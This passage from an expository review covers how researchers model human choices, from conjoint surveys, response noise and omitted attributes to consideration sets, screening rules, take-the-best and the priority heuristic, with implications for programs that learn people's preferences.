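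About 4,100 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then made 15 choices each. With no added attributes, a candidate from the respondent's own party was 19.8 percentage points more likely to win. This effect never fell below 14.7 points, however many attributes the researchers added. A second sample of 2,786 people from a survey company gave similar results, although the effect of sharing the respondent's position on same-sex marriage fell from 19.0 points to 12.2 with 35 added attributes. People can evidently pick out a few attributes they care about from a long list of unimportant ones.

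The researchers repeated the experiment with 3,307 people and hotel rooms, this time adding attributes that guests might care about, such as the pillow material. The effects fell much further:

| Core attribute of the room | Effect with no additions | Effect with 18 additions |
|---|---|---|
| Ocean view instead of mountain view | 17.5 points | 8.2 points |
| King bed and small couch instead of queen bed and large couch | 9.8 points | 3.7 points |
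| Paid fast internet instead of free standard internet | −30.3 points | −13.1 points |

Bansak and colleagues attribute the decline to satisficing, meaning that respondents take shortcuts to save effort. They emphasise that all the effects shrank at a similar rate, so their relative sizes stayed about the same.

But the effects would have shrunk even if everyone had read and weighed every line. Suppose an ocean view is worth 1 unit, so that a room with one beats an otherwise identical room 73% of the time. Now let the other attributes favour one room or the other by 2 units, at random. Half the time, the room with the view is ahead by 3 units and wins 95% of choices. The other half, it is behind by 1 unit and wins 27%. On average it wins 61%, so its advantage over a coin toss has fallen from 23 points to 11, even though the view is worth as much as before. The effects in the hotel study may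 therefore have shrunk partly because people used many of the added attributes. If so, a model with only the original four would have missed much of what people wanted, even though its four estimates would have kept their relative sizes.

### What adding up part-worths misses

Political scientists usually report the average effect of each attribute, taken over all respondents and all values of the other attributes. Opposite effects can cancel out in this average. Suppose a busy street raises a flat's value by 2 units for half of renters and lowers it by 2 for the rest. The first group then chooses a flat on a busy street over an otherwise identical one on a quiet street 88% of the time, and the second group does so 12% of the time. The overall rate is 50%, so the street appears not to matter, even though it strongly affects choices in both groups. Effects can also cancel within one person,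 if an attribute makes some combinations more appealing and others less.

Ham, Imai and Janson (2022), in *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis*, devised a test for whether an attribute matters in any way. They fit a machine-learning model that includes the attribute's own effect and its interactions with other attributes and with respondents' characteristics, then combine these estimates into a single score. Next, they replace the attribute's values with fresh random draws, leave everyone's answers unchanged, and recompute the score. Respondents never saw the new values, so the new score reflects chance alone. They repeat this 2,000 times to estimate how often chance produces a score as high as the original.

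They applied the test to a well-known survey by Hainmueller and Hopkins, in which 1,396 US citizens each saw five pairs of immigrants, described by nine attributes, and chose one from each pair. The average effects of coming from Mexico and from European countries were similar, so Hainmueller and Hopkins concluded that there was little evidence of a penalty specific to Mexicans. In the new test, chance produced a score as high as the real one only 4.2% of the time, so some respondents probably did treat Mexican and European immigrants differently in some circumstances. An earlier reanalysis by Newman and Malhotra suggests that this happened among respondents who felt much warmer towards their own ethnic group than towards others. For these respondents, having a skilled profession changed an immigrant's chances by different amounts for Mexicans and Europeans.

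Ham and colleagues also reanalysed a survey of 1,583 people by Ono and Burden, who had found that voters penalised women running for president but not for Congress. Using the new test, Ham and colleagues found that gender mattered for congressional candidates too.

Both results show that an additive model fitted to the average respondent can be wrong about which attributes matter. They don't show how many more choices a richer model would predict correctly. With nearly 7,000 choices about immigrants, even a small interaction could pass the test, and 4.2% is only just below the customary 5% threshold. The test may also have missed some interactions, because its model includes only those between two variables (conjoint samples are usually too small for more) and drops an interaction if neither variable has an effect by itself.

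### How much of the rest is noise

When a model mispredicts a choice, it may have the wrong rule, or the person may have answered almost at random. To find out how often people do that, Clayton and colleagues reran eight published political science studies, on subjects ranging from housing developments to climate agreements. Each of 3,289 Americans took part in two of them. After five choices, they saw the first pair again with left and right swapped.

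The original findings held up well, with a median correlation of 0.9 between the published effects and the new ones. But when individuals saw the same pair again, they picked the same profile only 77% of the time (73.0% to 80.7% across the eight studies). None of the 9,472 participants in the wider project mentioned having seen a pair before, which suggests they weren't trying to be consistent.

The same people can be quite sure about single attributes. In a separate survey, Clayton and colleagues asked people directly about their party and two policies, then asked again about a week later. Between 86.7% and 97.4% gave the same answer both times, compared with 79.5% for choices between candidates who differed on such attributes. Much of the noise therefore seems to come from trading one attribute off against another.

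By the same calculation as for chatbot answers, a repeat rate of 77% puts the noise ceiling at about 87% if people waver equally on every choice, and possibly as low as 77% if they waver only on near ties. Clayton and colleagues support the first assumption with an experiment in which the repeat rate hardly varied across 48 pairs of news articles. But those rates are averages over respondents, and a pair that is a near tie for one reader may be an easy choice for another. Every pair could therefore have the same average even if each person wavered only on near ties.

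Suppose an additive model predicts 70% of held-out choices. Noise accounts for between 13 and 23 of the 30 percentage points of error. The remaining 7 to 17 points come from interactions, differences between people that the model leaves out, and part-worths estimated from too few answers. On the completeness scale of Fudenberg and colleagues, with a coin toss as the naive rule, the model scores between 54% and 74%.

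Noise also makes effects look smaller than they are. If people reverse 15% of their answers at random, a true effect of 20 points shows up as 14, because each reversal both removes a correct answer and adds a wrong one. In a group that reverses 20%, the same effect shows up as 12. The two groups then seem to have different preferences, even though they differ only in consistency. Clayton and colleagues found that younger, non-white and male respondents were often less likely to give the same answer when a question was repeated. In the immigration data, women and men seemed to differ by 4 points in how they judged people who had previously entered the country without authorisation, but correcting for noise reduced the difference to half a point. Such a drop was unusual. Across 1,870 comparisons between groups, the correction widened the gap 82% of the time and reversed its direction 5% of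 the time, so real differences are often larger than the raw data suggest.

### Attributes the researcher left out

A conjoint study can only detect attributes that the researcher put in the table. According to Bansak and colleagues, studies in political science and public policy rarely use more than ten. If people seem to use four of seven attributes, the study has shown that the other three matter little over the levels tested. It can't count attributes that nobody listed, and some of those, such as how a flat feels when you walk in, would be hard to put in a table.

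Attributes left out of a study can still affect the answers, because people guess at them. A voter who learns only a candidate's party will use it to guess the candidate's position on same-sex marriage, so part of the measured effect of party is the effect of that assumed position. Bansak and colleagues call this masking. The estimate correctly measures how party affects choices when people know nothing about the candidate's positions, but the effect will probably shrink once people learn those positions.

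Renters do the same when a table doesn't mention noise. Some will suspect that a cheap flat near the centre is above a bar, and turn it down. The model then learns that low rent is less attractive than it really is. If the next batch of listings states the noise level, the model will undervalue every flat that is cheap and quiet.

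## How people screen options before choosing

In a conjoint survey, a renter usually compares two or three flats at a time, but a listings site may offer several hundred. Most people won't weigh every attribute of every flat, so they discard most of the options by some quick rule and compare only the rest. Market researchers call this process consider-then-choose, and they call the few remaining options the consideration set.

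An option that fails at the first stage is rejected regardless of its other qualities. In 2008, Buick tied with Lexus for first place in a study of car dependability. Yet about half of American consumers, and almost two-thirds of Californians, rejected cars from Buick's parent company, General Motors, without evaluating them (Hauser, Ding and Gaskin, 2009, *Non-Compensatory (and Compensatory) Models of Consideration-Set Decisions*). Sales figures alone would not show whether these people had rejected Buicks after comparing them with other cars or had never considered them.

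### How small consideration sets are

Hauser and Wernerfelt (1990), in *An Evaluation Cost Model of Consideration Sets*, collected estimates of how many brands people consider for products with 6 to 47 brands on the market. People considered about two brands of air freshener, three or four of deodorant and five of laundry detergent. For cars, the figure was two in Norway and eight in the United States. Some of the variation probably comes from how researchers count. The lowest figure for beer, 2.6, is the number of brands people bought over two years, while the highest, 7.0, is an estimate of how many they would consider.

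Hauser and Wernerfelt also report a 1978 calculation of how much the first stage matters. Knowing which brands people considered accounted for 78% of the uncertainty that a model of their choices could explain, and their preferences among those brands accounted for the other 22%. Picking out one of 32 equally likely brands takes five yes-or-no questions and picking out one of four takes two, so learning which four brands someone considers saves three questions. Preferences also matter in the first stage, because people use them to decide which brands to consider.

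### When another option is worth considering

Hauser and Wernerfelt explain small sets as a trade-off. Every option a person considers takes time and thought, but the best of a larger set is likely to be better. Someone who already considers n options should add another if

E[max(u₁, …, uₙ₊₁)] − E[max(u₁, …, uₙ)] > dₙ₊₁

where uᵢ is the utility of option i on a particular occasion, net of its price, E is the average over occasions, and dₙ₊₁ is the cost of considering the extra option each time.

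Suppose someone eats out every Friday and knows many restaurants that are equally good on average. Each restaurant's value to them on a given evening varies independently, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of $10. Considering a restaurant means checking its menu and whether it has a table, which takes $2 worth of effort.

| Restaurants considered | Average value of the best one, compared with a random pick | Gain from the last one added |
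|---|---|---|
| 2 | $5.64 | $5.64 |
| 3 | $8.46 | $2.82 |
| 4 | $10.29 | $1.83 |
| 5 | $11.63 | $1.34 |
| 6 | $12.67 | $1.04 |
| 7 | $13.52 | $0.85 |

This person considers three restaurants because a fourth isn't worth the effort. If an app cut the effort per restaurant to the equivalent of $1, the same person would consider six. A learner trained only on where they ate might infer that their tastes had broadened.

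An option can also meet the condition even if it is worse on average. Hauser and Wernerfelt give the example of retsina, a Greek wine that tastes of resin. Someone may keep a bottle for Greek guests and Greek food even though another wine would suit most of their dinners better.

The researchers suggest only that people's habits have roughly the same result as calculating these averages. To check the model, they compared its predictions with the number of brands people actually considered. For deodorants, it predicts that 31% of people consider one or two brands, 34% three and 20% four. The actual figures were 32%, 32% and 23%. This is weak support, because the researchers chose the average cost and its spread across people to fit these same data. They accept that other models might fit as well.

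A renter moves too rarely for variation between occasions to matter much, but doesn't know how good a flat is before visiting it. In *A marketing science perspective on recognition-based heuristics (and the fast-and-frugal paradigm)*, Hauser (2011) restates the condition for this case. Another visit is worthwhile if, on average, it would improve the best flat found by enough to justify the time and effort.

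Even the layout of a survey can change how much effort it takes to consider a product. Hauser, Ding and Gaskin report that people had smaller consideration sets when they marked the products they would consider than when they marked the ones they would reject. The rules they used to screen products seemed to change much less.

### The rules people screen by

A renter could screen flats by adding up each one's part-worths and keeping those above some total. Many people instead use a heuristic, a decision rule that ignores some of the available information. Most screening heuristics are noncompensatory, meaning strength on other attributes cannot make up for a failing on one.

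Suppose a renter has three tests: rent of at most $2,500, a commute of at most 40 minutes, and at least two bedrooms. Four flats are available:

- Ash Street costs $2,300, is 30 minutes from work and has two bedrooms, so it passes all three tests.
- Bell Road is a studio that costs $2,400 and is 35 minutes from work, so it passes two.
- Canal Street is a studio that costs $3,200 and is ten minutes from work, so it passes one.
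- Dock Lane is a studio that costs $3,000 and is an hour from work, so it passes none.

| Screening rule | What the renter keeps | Flats kept |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive | Flats that pass every test | Ash Street |
| Disjunctive | Flats that pass at least one test | Ash Street, Bell Road, Canal Street |
| Subset conjunctive | Flats that pass a minimum number of tests, here two | Ash Street, Bell Road |
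| Elimination by aspects | Flats that survive one test after another, starting with rent | Ash Street and Bell Road after the first two tests, Ash Street after the third |
| Disjunctions of conjunctions | Flats that satisfy at least one complete checklist, here either "at most $2,500 with two bedrooms" or "at most 15 minutes from work" | Ash Street, Canal Street |

The psychologist Amos Tversky proposed elimination by aspects in 1972. In his version, the order of the tests is partly random, and more important tests tend to come earlier. Many later researchers assume a fixed order. Someone who sees only which flats pass all the tests can't tell elimination by aspects from a conjunctive rule, because the order doesn't affect which flats pass them all.

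Laroche, Kim and Matsui (2003), in *Which decision heuristics are used in consideration set formation?*, compared five rules for beer brands and fast-food outlets and found that people used the conjunctive rule most often. The last rule in the table came out of interviews with 38 car buyers, described in Dzyabura (2012), *Essays on Modeling and Measurement of Consumers' Decision Strategies*. The buyers went through 100 real cars, usually spending a few seconds on each, and explained their decisions. Independent judges classified 29 of them (76%) as using noncompensatory rules. Some buyers had more than one checklist. One would consider a Toyota Yaris for its styling, room and mileage, but also an Infiniti because it was "a kind of a hotrod", although hotrods usually have poor room and mileage.

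### Testing the rules on GPS devices

*Disjunctions of Conjunctions, Cognitive Simplicity, and Consideration Sets* (Hauser, Toubia and colleagues, 2010) tested whether such rules predict what people will consider. The researchers showed each respondent 32 handheld GPS devices that varied on 16 features, including brand, price, display and battery life, and asked which ones they would consider. After a task meant to clear their memory, respondents did the same for a second set of 32. The researchers fitted each model to a person's decisions on the first set and tested it on the second. They kept 580 respondents for the analysis.

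Disjunctions of conjunctions can fit any set of answers. A checklist that specifies all 16 features describes a single device, so a collection of such checklists can reproduce anyone's decisions by listing every device they kept, but it doesn't predict their decisions about the next 32. If each feature had only two levels, a checklist could require either level or ignore the feature, which allows about 43 million different checklists. As in the earlier count, only 34,112 of them have between one and four conditions.

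The researchers therefore restricted the models to checklists short enough that a person could plausibly keep them in mind, and this improved the models' predictions. The restricted models did better than all ten alternatives tested, which were five simpler rules each fitted in two ways. They did better both on an information-theoretic measure and on hit rate, the share of devices whose acceptance or rejection a model predicts correctly. Dzyabura, a co-author, adds that the result held for four ways of recording decisions, for a representative German sample and for American students, and for pictures and text.

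The best additive model came within one or two percentage points on hit rate. Small gaps are common on this measure because most products are easy to predict. If people consider 20% of products, a model that predicts they will consider nothing has a hit rate of 80%, and randomly guessing that they will consider 20% of products scores 68%. A gap of two points could therefore be a sizeable part of the possible improvement. Hauser, Ding and Gaskin caution that the study covered one product, in conditions chosen to favour noncompensatory rules.

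A single short checklist was enough for all but 7.1% of respondents. People's screening rules may really be simple, but a short rule can also predict better when the true rule is complicated and there is too little data to find it. Hauser compares restricting rules to short ones with machine learning methods that limit a model's complexity, often arbitrarily, so that it doesn't fit random errors.

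The set of devices also made long checklists hard to detect. In a balanced design, a condition on a two-level feature rules out half the devices. Four such conditions leave about two of the 32, and five leave about one. Anyone with nine requirements would probably have had to drop some to find a device worth considering.

Some people apply many conditions when they screen options. Hauser describes a study in which more than 200 people explained how they would choose a car, knowing they might win one chosen according to their answers. A typical participant, whom the researchers call Maria, used nine conditions. She wanted a stylish, sporty coupe with a sunroof, good handling, moderate fuel economy and a moderate price, in any colour except black, white or silver. Most rules in the study were simple in form, but a learner would need many examples to recover all nine of Maria's conditions from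 her decisions alone.

### Similar accuracy, different advice

The additive and screening models of GPS devices made opposite predictions about what would happen if a device switched from Garmin to Magellan, the two brands in the study. The additive model predicted that the device would gain market share, because Magellan had the higher average part-worth. In the screening model, brand made no difference to 88% of respondents. The other 12% screened by brand, and 82% of them preferred Garmin. About 10% of all respondents therefore insisted on a Garmin and about 2% on a Magellan, so the screening model predicted that the device would lose market share.

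The models also gave different predictions for an extra bright display, the most important feature according to the additive model. The additive model predicted that adding one and raising the price by $50 would increase market share by 11%, while the screening model predicted 2%. People who insisted on a bright display also tended to rule out expensive devices, so many of those attracted by the display would have rejected the new price. The additive model doesn't account for this link because it simply adds together the average effects of the display and the higher price.

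Nobody launched these devices, so we don't know which forecasts were right. The screening model predicted the second set of devices slightly better, which counts in its favour. But hit rate averages over all the devices, while each forecast depends on how particular groups respond to one change. A model can be wrong about the 12% who care about brand and lose very little accuracy overall.

### Evidence from other products

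Hauser, Ding and Gaskin reviewed 132 articles on screening and summarised what studies of different products had found:

| Product | Share of people who screened or used a simple rule | How well the noncompensatory model fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 92% noncompensatory | Better |
| Air conditioners | 89% screened | Not reported |
| Mobile phones | 78% used a mixed rule | Equal to an additive model |
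| Cars | 76% used a simple rule | Not reported |
| Computers | 58% lexicographic | Equal to an additive model |
| Smartphones | 56% lexicographic | Equal to an additive model |
| GPS devices | Not reported | Better |

The percentages are not directly comparable. The figure for cars comes from the 38 interviews, in which judges heard people explain themselves. For cameras, researchers saw only people's choices among six cameras and an option to buy none, and used a statistical model to infer that 92% of people had probably screened. When an additive model fits the choices equally well, the inference depends heavily on which rules the researchers included.

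The review concludes that noncompensatory rules are common, but that it is hard to predict choices better than an unrestricted additive model does. Additive models can imitate many screening rules by giving a few attributes very large weights. To prevent this, researchers also fit additive models in which no attribute can be more than, say, four times as important as another. These restricted models usually predict worse than screening rules. The studies therefore support the view that a few attributes dominate the first stage, but researchers often can't tell from them whether people apply strict cutoffs or just very unequal weights.

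The difference may be larger for complicated products. Hauser reports that in a study of cars with 53 attribute levels, such as a particular brand or body type, noncompensatory models described people's decisions much better than additive ones. Bremer, Heitmann and Schreiner (2017) warn in *When and how to infer heuristic consideration set rules of consumers* that hierarchical Bayes, a standard conjoint method, cannot fully capture every screening heuristic.

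People can also state their rules. In one experiment, respondents wrote an email to a friend who would buy a mobile phone for them. One respondent from Hong Kong set a budget of about $2,000, ruled out pink, asked for a camera of at least one megapixel and preferred certain brands. Three weeks later, rules taken from such emails were as good as rules inferred from people's earlier decisions at predicting which phones they would consider. Asking people for their rules is especially useful for products with many features, since they can name their requirements without judging thousands of examples.

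### When a cutoff is not a preference

People's stated cutoffs are often not absolute. Conjoint researchers have long asked people which features they would find unacceptable, and Hauser, Ding and Gaskin note that respondents then "happily choose profiles with unacceptable levels". Some models therefore penalize an option that fails a cutoff rather than ruling it out.

People also rule out options because of attributes they don't dislike in themselves. Hauser gives the example of a car buyer who considers only cars in a certain price range. The buyer would like to pay as little as possible, but skips the cheapest cars because they are unlikely to have the right features. The same buyer would still be interested in a Maybach, a luxury car that normally costs far more, if it were priced at $10,000. The price cutoff saves time because price is usually a good guide to a car's features. A learner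 that mistook this cutoff for a preference would infer that the buyer dislikes low prices, and would reject the $10,000 Maybach.

People may not have screening rules until they need them. In another study that Hauser describes, respondents completed several demanding tasks that measured how they decide. Whichever task came later was much better at predicting what they would consider one to three weeks afterwards. One respondent said that comparing features had shown them what they preferred. A learner that relies on someone's first answers about an unfamiliar product may therefore record a rule that the person is still working out.

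### Inferring consideration sets from choices

Most records of real purchases show what people chose but not which options they considered. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021), in *What do Consumers Consider Before they Choose?*, found a way to infer which options people considered from how their choices respond to changes in the options. In standard models where everyone considers everything, the effect of option A's price on demand for option B equals the effect of B's price on demand for A. This symmetry can fail when a price change also affects which options people consider.

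Suppose 1,000 people have insurance plan A and will keep it unless they look at plan B. Now, 200 of them look and half of those switch, so B gets 100 customers. If B cuts its price by $10, 60% of the 200 switch, and B gets 120. If A instead raises its price by $10, the price gap is the same as after B's cut, so 60% of those who look still switch. But the increase also prompts 50 more people to look, so B gets 150 customers. The two price changes would have had the same effect if everyone had considered both plans all along, so the extra 30 customers show that some people had not been paying attention.

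In the 2017 working paper, Abaluck and Adams tested the method in a laboratory experiment. They recovered people's preferences and their chances of considering each item using only their final choices. They also applied the method to hotel bookings on Expedia and to Medicare Part D, the American government's prescription drug insurance. In slides from 2019, they warn that researchers who wrongly assume people consider every option will get biased estimates of preferences and cannot predict what would happen if people became aware of more options.

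*Discrete choice in marketing through the lens of rational inattention* (2023) starts from the effort that attention takes, as Hauser and Wernerfelt did. In its model, people weigh that effort when deciding how much information to process about each option. Consideration sets and ignored attributes both result from this decision and depend on which other options are available. A renter might therefore check the commute for one batch of listings and ignore it for the next, even though a short commute matters just as much to them.

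The method of Abaluck and Adams-Prassl works only if changes in the options affect what people consider. If the same 200 customers looked at plan B regardless of prices, the two price changes would have equal effects, and there would be no asymmetry to measure. The other 800 would appear to strongly prefer plan A, although many might switch if they were shown plan B.

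## Choosing by one or a few reasons

Screening may cut several hundred flats down to two or three, but the renter still has to pick one. The renter could weigh every attribute, or find one on which a flat is clearly better and take that flat. Psychologists have studied such shortcuts mainly with questions of fact, such as which of two cities is larger, because they can check the answers. They have claimed that rules based on one or a few reasons are often accurate and that people use them, but the first claim has much better support.

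### Search, stop, decide

In *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) build what they call fast and frugal heuristics from three parts. A search rule sets the order in which someone looks up information, a stopping rule sets when the search ends, and a decision rule turns that information into a choice.

The best-known example is take-the-best. *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996) tested it on the task of choosing the larger of two German cities. The method uses cues, which are facts that help predict the answer, such as whether a city has a football team in the top league. When only one of the two cities has such a team, that city is larger 87% of the time, so the cue has a validity of 0.87. Someone using take-the-best looks up cues from most to least valid, stops at the first one that favours either city, and chooses that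 city. Someone using tallying looks up every cue and chooses the city with more cues in its favour.

The validities below come from Gigerenzer and Goldstein, but the three cities are invented.

| Cue | Validity | City A | City B | City C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once hosted a major exposition | 0.91 | Yes | No | No |
| Has a top-league football team | 0.87 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is on the intercity train line | 0.78 | No | Yes | No |
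| Is a state capital | 0.77 | No | No | Yes |
| Has a university | 0.71 | Yes | Yes | No |

Take-the-best picks A over B after one cue, because only A has hosted an exposition. Tallying picks B, by three points to two. B and C tie on the first two cues, so take-the-best goes on to the train line and picks B. Tallying also picks B over C, again by three points to two. Unlike tallying, take-the-best is noncompensatory, as are most screening rules.

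The full version has an earlier step, in which someone who has heard of only one of the two cities chooses that one. Gigerenzer and Goldstein asked 26 Chicago students which German cities they recognised. When a recognised city was compared with an unrecognised one, the recognised city was larger about 80% of the time. Someone who recognises half the cities but knows nothing else about them can use this step on about half of all pairs. If they get 80% of those right and guess on the rest, they score 65% overall. If they had heard of every city but still knew nothing else about them, they would have to guess every time and score only 50%.

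### How accurate simple rules are

Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated people with different amounts of knowledge and tested them on all 3,403 pairs of the 83 largest German cities. Averaged over all levels of knowledge, take-the-best was right 65.8% of the time and tallying 65.6%. Multiple regression, which weights all the cues to best fit the data, scored 65.7%, even though it used the true populations to set its weights. Take-the-best looked up about six facts per pair, of a possible 20. The order of the cues mattered little, since a rule that looked them up in random order and stopped at the first one that favoured either city still scored 64.7%.

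Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein later compared such rules on 20 datasets, with questions ranging from professors' salaries to how long mammals sleep. Todd and Gigerenzer report the averages:

| Rule | Cues used, out of 7.7 | Correct on the data used for fitting | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Cues in random order | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |
| Equal weights, much like tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
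| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression fitted the known data best but lost nine points on new data, while take-the-best lost four. With few examples, regression adjusts its weights to chance patterns in the sample, which is called overfitting. Take-the-best learns only the order in which to check the reasons, so it overfits less.

Todd and Gigerenzer call a heuristic ecologically rational to the extent that it suits the environment in which someone uses it. Take-the-best suits environments where each cue outweighs all the later ones together, because the cues after the first difference can't reverse the choice. It also does comparatively well when there are many objects and few cues. But Chater, Oaksford and colleagues found in *Fast, frugal, and rational* (2003) that take-the-best did well but not noticeably better than several other models of how people think.

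Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference under Extreme Priors*, give a mathematical account of why ignoring information can help. Like hierarchical Bayes, a Bayesian regression combines the data with a starting assumption about the weights, called a prior. Suppose the prior sets every weight at 1.5, and the data alone give 3 for one cue and 1 for another. If the prior counts four times as much as the data, the estimates become 1.8 and 1.4. If it counts infinitely more, both stay at 1.5, and the regression becomes tallying, which adds up equally weighted cues.

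In the paper's version, the learner knows the direction of each cue but has the same prior for the size of every weight. Take-the-best comes from a different prior, which makes the model disregard correlations between cues. When that prior is at its strongest, the model evaluates each cue separately, which gives the cue order that take-the-best uses. With either prior, the model becomes ordinary regression when the prior has no influence.

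Models between the two extremes did better than either in all the paper's simulations. The heuristics beat regression because they build in assumptions that are roughly true of many environments, but giving the extra information a small weight worked even better than discarding it. The same should hold for a program that learns someone's preferences. It can start by assuming that a few attributes dominate, and give up that assumption if enough choices contradict it.

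### Whether people use them

Gigerenzer and Goldstein assumed for their simulations that people use take-the-best, without testing it. Bröder (2000) tested this assumption in *Assessing the Empirical Validity of the "Take-The-Best" Heuristic*. In two of his experiments, people predicted which of two companies' shares would do better and could pay for up to four facts about the companies. Bröder classified about 65% of participants as using take-the-best when facts were expensive, and about 15% when facts were cheap or free. Participants could buy the facts only in order of validity, which probably made take-the-best more common.

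In *Take the Best or Look at the Rest?* (2003), Newell and Shanks let people buy facts about two shares in any order. They checked whether people kept buying after finding a fact that favoured either share, which breaks take-the-best's stopping rule. In their first experiment, 16 people learned from 60 examples and then made 120 predictions, paying a penny for each fact. People who earned 5p for a correct answer bought unnecessary facts on 15% of trials, and people who earned 10p did so on 64%. Only one of the 16 behaved as take-the-best predicts, apart from swapping the order of the two least useful cues, whose validities were almost equal.

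The next two experiments made the heuristic easier to use. When Newell and Shanks told 12 people how the facts ranked, most bought them in the right order, but on average they still bought unnecessary ones on 44% of trials. Some said that the better-looking share sometimes lost, so they didn't trust one fact alone. The third experiment removed this element of chance, and the rate fell to 25%. Of its 24 participants, 11 searched in the right order and usually stopped when take-the-best would.

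Nine of the other 13 bought unnecessary facts on more than a fifth of trials, which cost them money. One participant who bought all four facts every time earned £0.75, while another who was equally accurate but never bought an unnecessary fact earned £3.47.

The third experiment included eight pairs in which the best cue pointed to the wrong share. Eleven people followed that cue on all eight when they had to buy facts one at a time on a computer. When they later saw the same pairs on paper, with every fact visible and free, only two did. From the paper answers alone, a researcher would conclude that almost nobody decides by one reason, but the computer data suggest that nearly half do.

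In *Challenging some common beliefs*, Bröder and Newell (2008) reviewed their own work and concluded that people initially prefer to gather and combine information, at least when it is easy to get. In one experiment, 38% of participants kept buying a useless fact. Bröder and Newell also raise the possibility that people have a single decision procedure and vary only how much evidence they require.

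The four cues in the study by Newell and Shanks had validities of 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.69. If the cues are independent, the best one gives odds of 4 to 1. Someone satisfied with 3 to 1 will stop there, as in take-the-best. Someone who wants 10 to 1 will buy the next cue. If it agrees, the odds rise to 12 to 1 and they will stop. If it disagrees, they will buy all four, because even two more cues in favour of the original choice bring the odds only to about 7 to 1. A learner could describe each person with one number, the odds they require. Bröder and Newell say that the data don't yet show whether people switch between rules or adjust such a threshold.

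### From facts to preferences

When someone chooses a flat for themselves, there is no outside answer to check the choice against, so attributes such as rent and commute have no validities. Their order has to come from what the renter cares about. Take-the-best's success at judging city sizes doesn't show that the renter stops at the first attribute on which two flats differ.

That success is more relevant to a program trying to predict which flat the renter will choose. This question has a right answer, and the program usually has few examples to learn from. A rule based on one reason may therefore give the best predictions available, even if the renter weighs everything.

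People also infer facts about products when they shop. *Heuristic Decision Making* (Kurz-Milcke and Gigerenzer, 2007) describes an experiment by Hoyer and Brown with three jars of peanut butter. In a blind test, people identified the best product 59% of the time. The researchers then put a worse product in a jar with a famous label and the best one in a jar with an unknown label. After tasting, 73% of another group chose the famous label and 20% chose the best product. When all three jars held the same peanut butter, 75% chose the famous label. These people probably wanted good peanut butter and took the name as a sign of quality, but a learner would record a strong preference for the brand.

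Hauser explains how one attribute can be enough to choose by in some markets. Suppose every detergent that cleans better is also harsher on fabrics. A shopper who knows this and cares about both qualities can still choose by cleaning power alone, because it also indicates how gentle a detergent is.

Kurz-Milcke and Gigerenzer also use product choices to argue that consumers decide by one attribute at a time. Yee and colleagues had people rank 32 smartphones, then used these rankings to predict how the same people would rank new ones. For 57% of respondents, a lexicographic order predicted at least as well as a hierarchical Bayes model that added up part-worths. In a similar study of computers, the figure was 75%. Both figures include ties, and the additive model predicted better for the other 43% of smartphone respondents.

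### The priority heuristic

Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *The Priority Heuristic* (2006), proposed a similar rule for choices between gambles, where people's preferences are the only standard. For two gambles that each offer a larger and a smaller gain, it works as follows:

1. Compare the minimum gains. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest gain on offer, choose the gamble with the higher minimum.
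2. If not, compare the probabilities of the minimum gains. If they differ by at least ten percentage points, choose the gamble with the lower probability of its minimum.
3. If not, choose the gamble with the higher maximum gain.

Suppose someone can have €3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of €4,000. The minimum gains, €3,000 and nothing, differ by far more than €400, so the heuristic picks the certain €3,000. If both chances of winning are divided by four, the choice is between a 25% chance of €3,000 and a 20% chance of €4,000. Both minimum gains are now zero. The chances of getting nothing, 75% and 80%, are too close to settle the choice, so the heuristic picks the gamble with the €4,000 prize.

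Most people switch in the same way, which violates expected utility theory. Dividing both probabilities by four also divides both expected utilities by four, so whichever gamble was better before should still be better. Economists usually explain the switch by adding adjustable functions that distort probabilities. The priority heuristic predicts it without combining probabilities and payoffs.

Brandstätter and colleagues chose the order of the steps partly from earlier research, which suggested people consider outcomes before probabilities and try to avoid the worst outcome. To find out what comes after the minimum gain, they gave 41 students four choices in which the minimum gains were equal. One choice was between a 50% chance of €500 and a 10% chance of €2,500. On average, 81% of the students chose the gamble that was more likely to pay something, so the probability of the minimum gain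 comes before the maximum gain.

In all four choices, the two gambles had almost the same average payout, so the results show how people choose between gambles of similar value, but not what they do when one is worth much more. In such cases, the heuristic can give odd answers. For example, it picks a 50% chance of €1,000, worth €500 on average, over a 35% chance of €10,000, worth €3,500 on average.

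Brandstätter and colleagues reported that the priority heuristic correctly predicted the majority's choice in 87% of 260 problems, more than the rival theories they tested. It did worse when one gamble's expected value was more than twice the other's. Predicting the majority's choice also doesn't show that the heuristic describes how any one person decides.

Glöckner and Betsch (2008), in *Do People Make Decisions Under Risk Based on Ignorance?*, found that the heuristic predicted individuals' choices between gambles accurately when cumulative prospect theory made the same prediction, and very inaccurately when it made a different one. People's decision times and the information they looked at didn't fit the heuristic either. Glöckner and Betsch suggest that earlier tests favoured the heuristic because they contained too few problems that could tell the two theories apart. The heuristic's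 supporters replied to critics that it applies to difficult choices, in which neither gamble is clearly better. This is a reasonable limit, but a learner would then also need to know which choices a person finds difficult and how they make the easy ones.

### What determines which rule people use

In 1989, Ford and colleagues reviewed 45 studies that tracked how people decided, for example by recording their eye movements or which facts they uncovered with a mouse. The choices included flats, microwaves and birth control methods. Kurz-Milcke and Gigerenzer report that the review found people mostly used noncompensatory rules, which don't trade attributes off against each other. People typically made such trade-offs only when there were few options and attributes, or after they had eliminated some of the options.

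Payne, Bettman and Johnson explained such changes by the effort each rule takes, which they measured by counting small mental steps. Suppose a renter compares ten flats on eight attributes by adding up weighted scores. This takes 239 steps: 80 to read the values, 80 to multiply them by their weights, 70 to add the results and nine to compare the totals. If the renter compares only the rents and there is a single cheapest flat, the choice takes 19 steps, ten to read the rents and nine to compare them. With two flats and three attributes, the weighted scores take 17 steps and comparing rents takes three. Simplifying therefore saves 220 steps in the first case but only 14 in the second.

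Payne, Bettman and Johnson also found that time pressure changed how people searched. In Rieskamp and Hoffrage's later study of inferences, people under time pressure looked up less information and tended to compare options on one attribute at a time. But Bröder and Newell question whether adding up several pieces of information is so hard. They argue that demanding conditions mainly affect how people choose a rule, and have less effect on how well they apply it.

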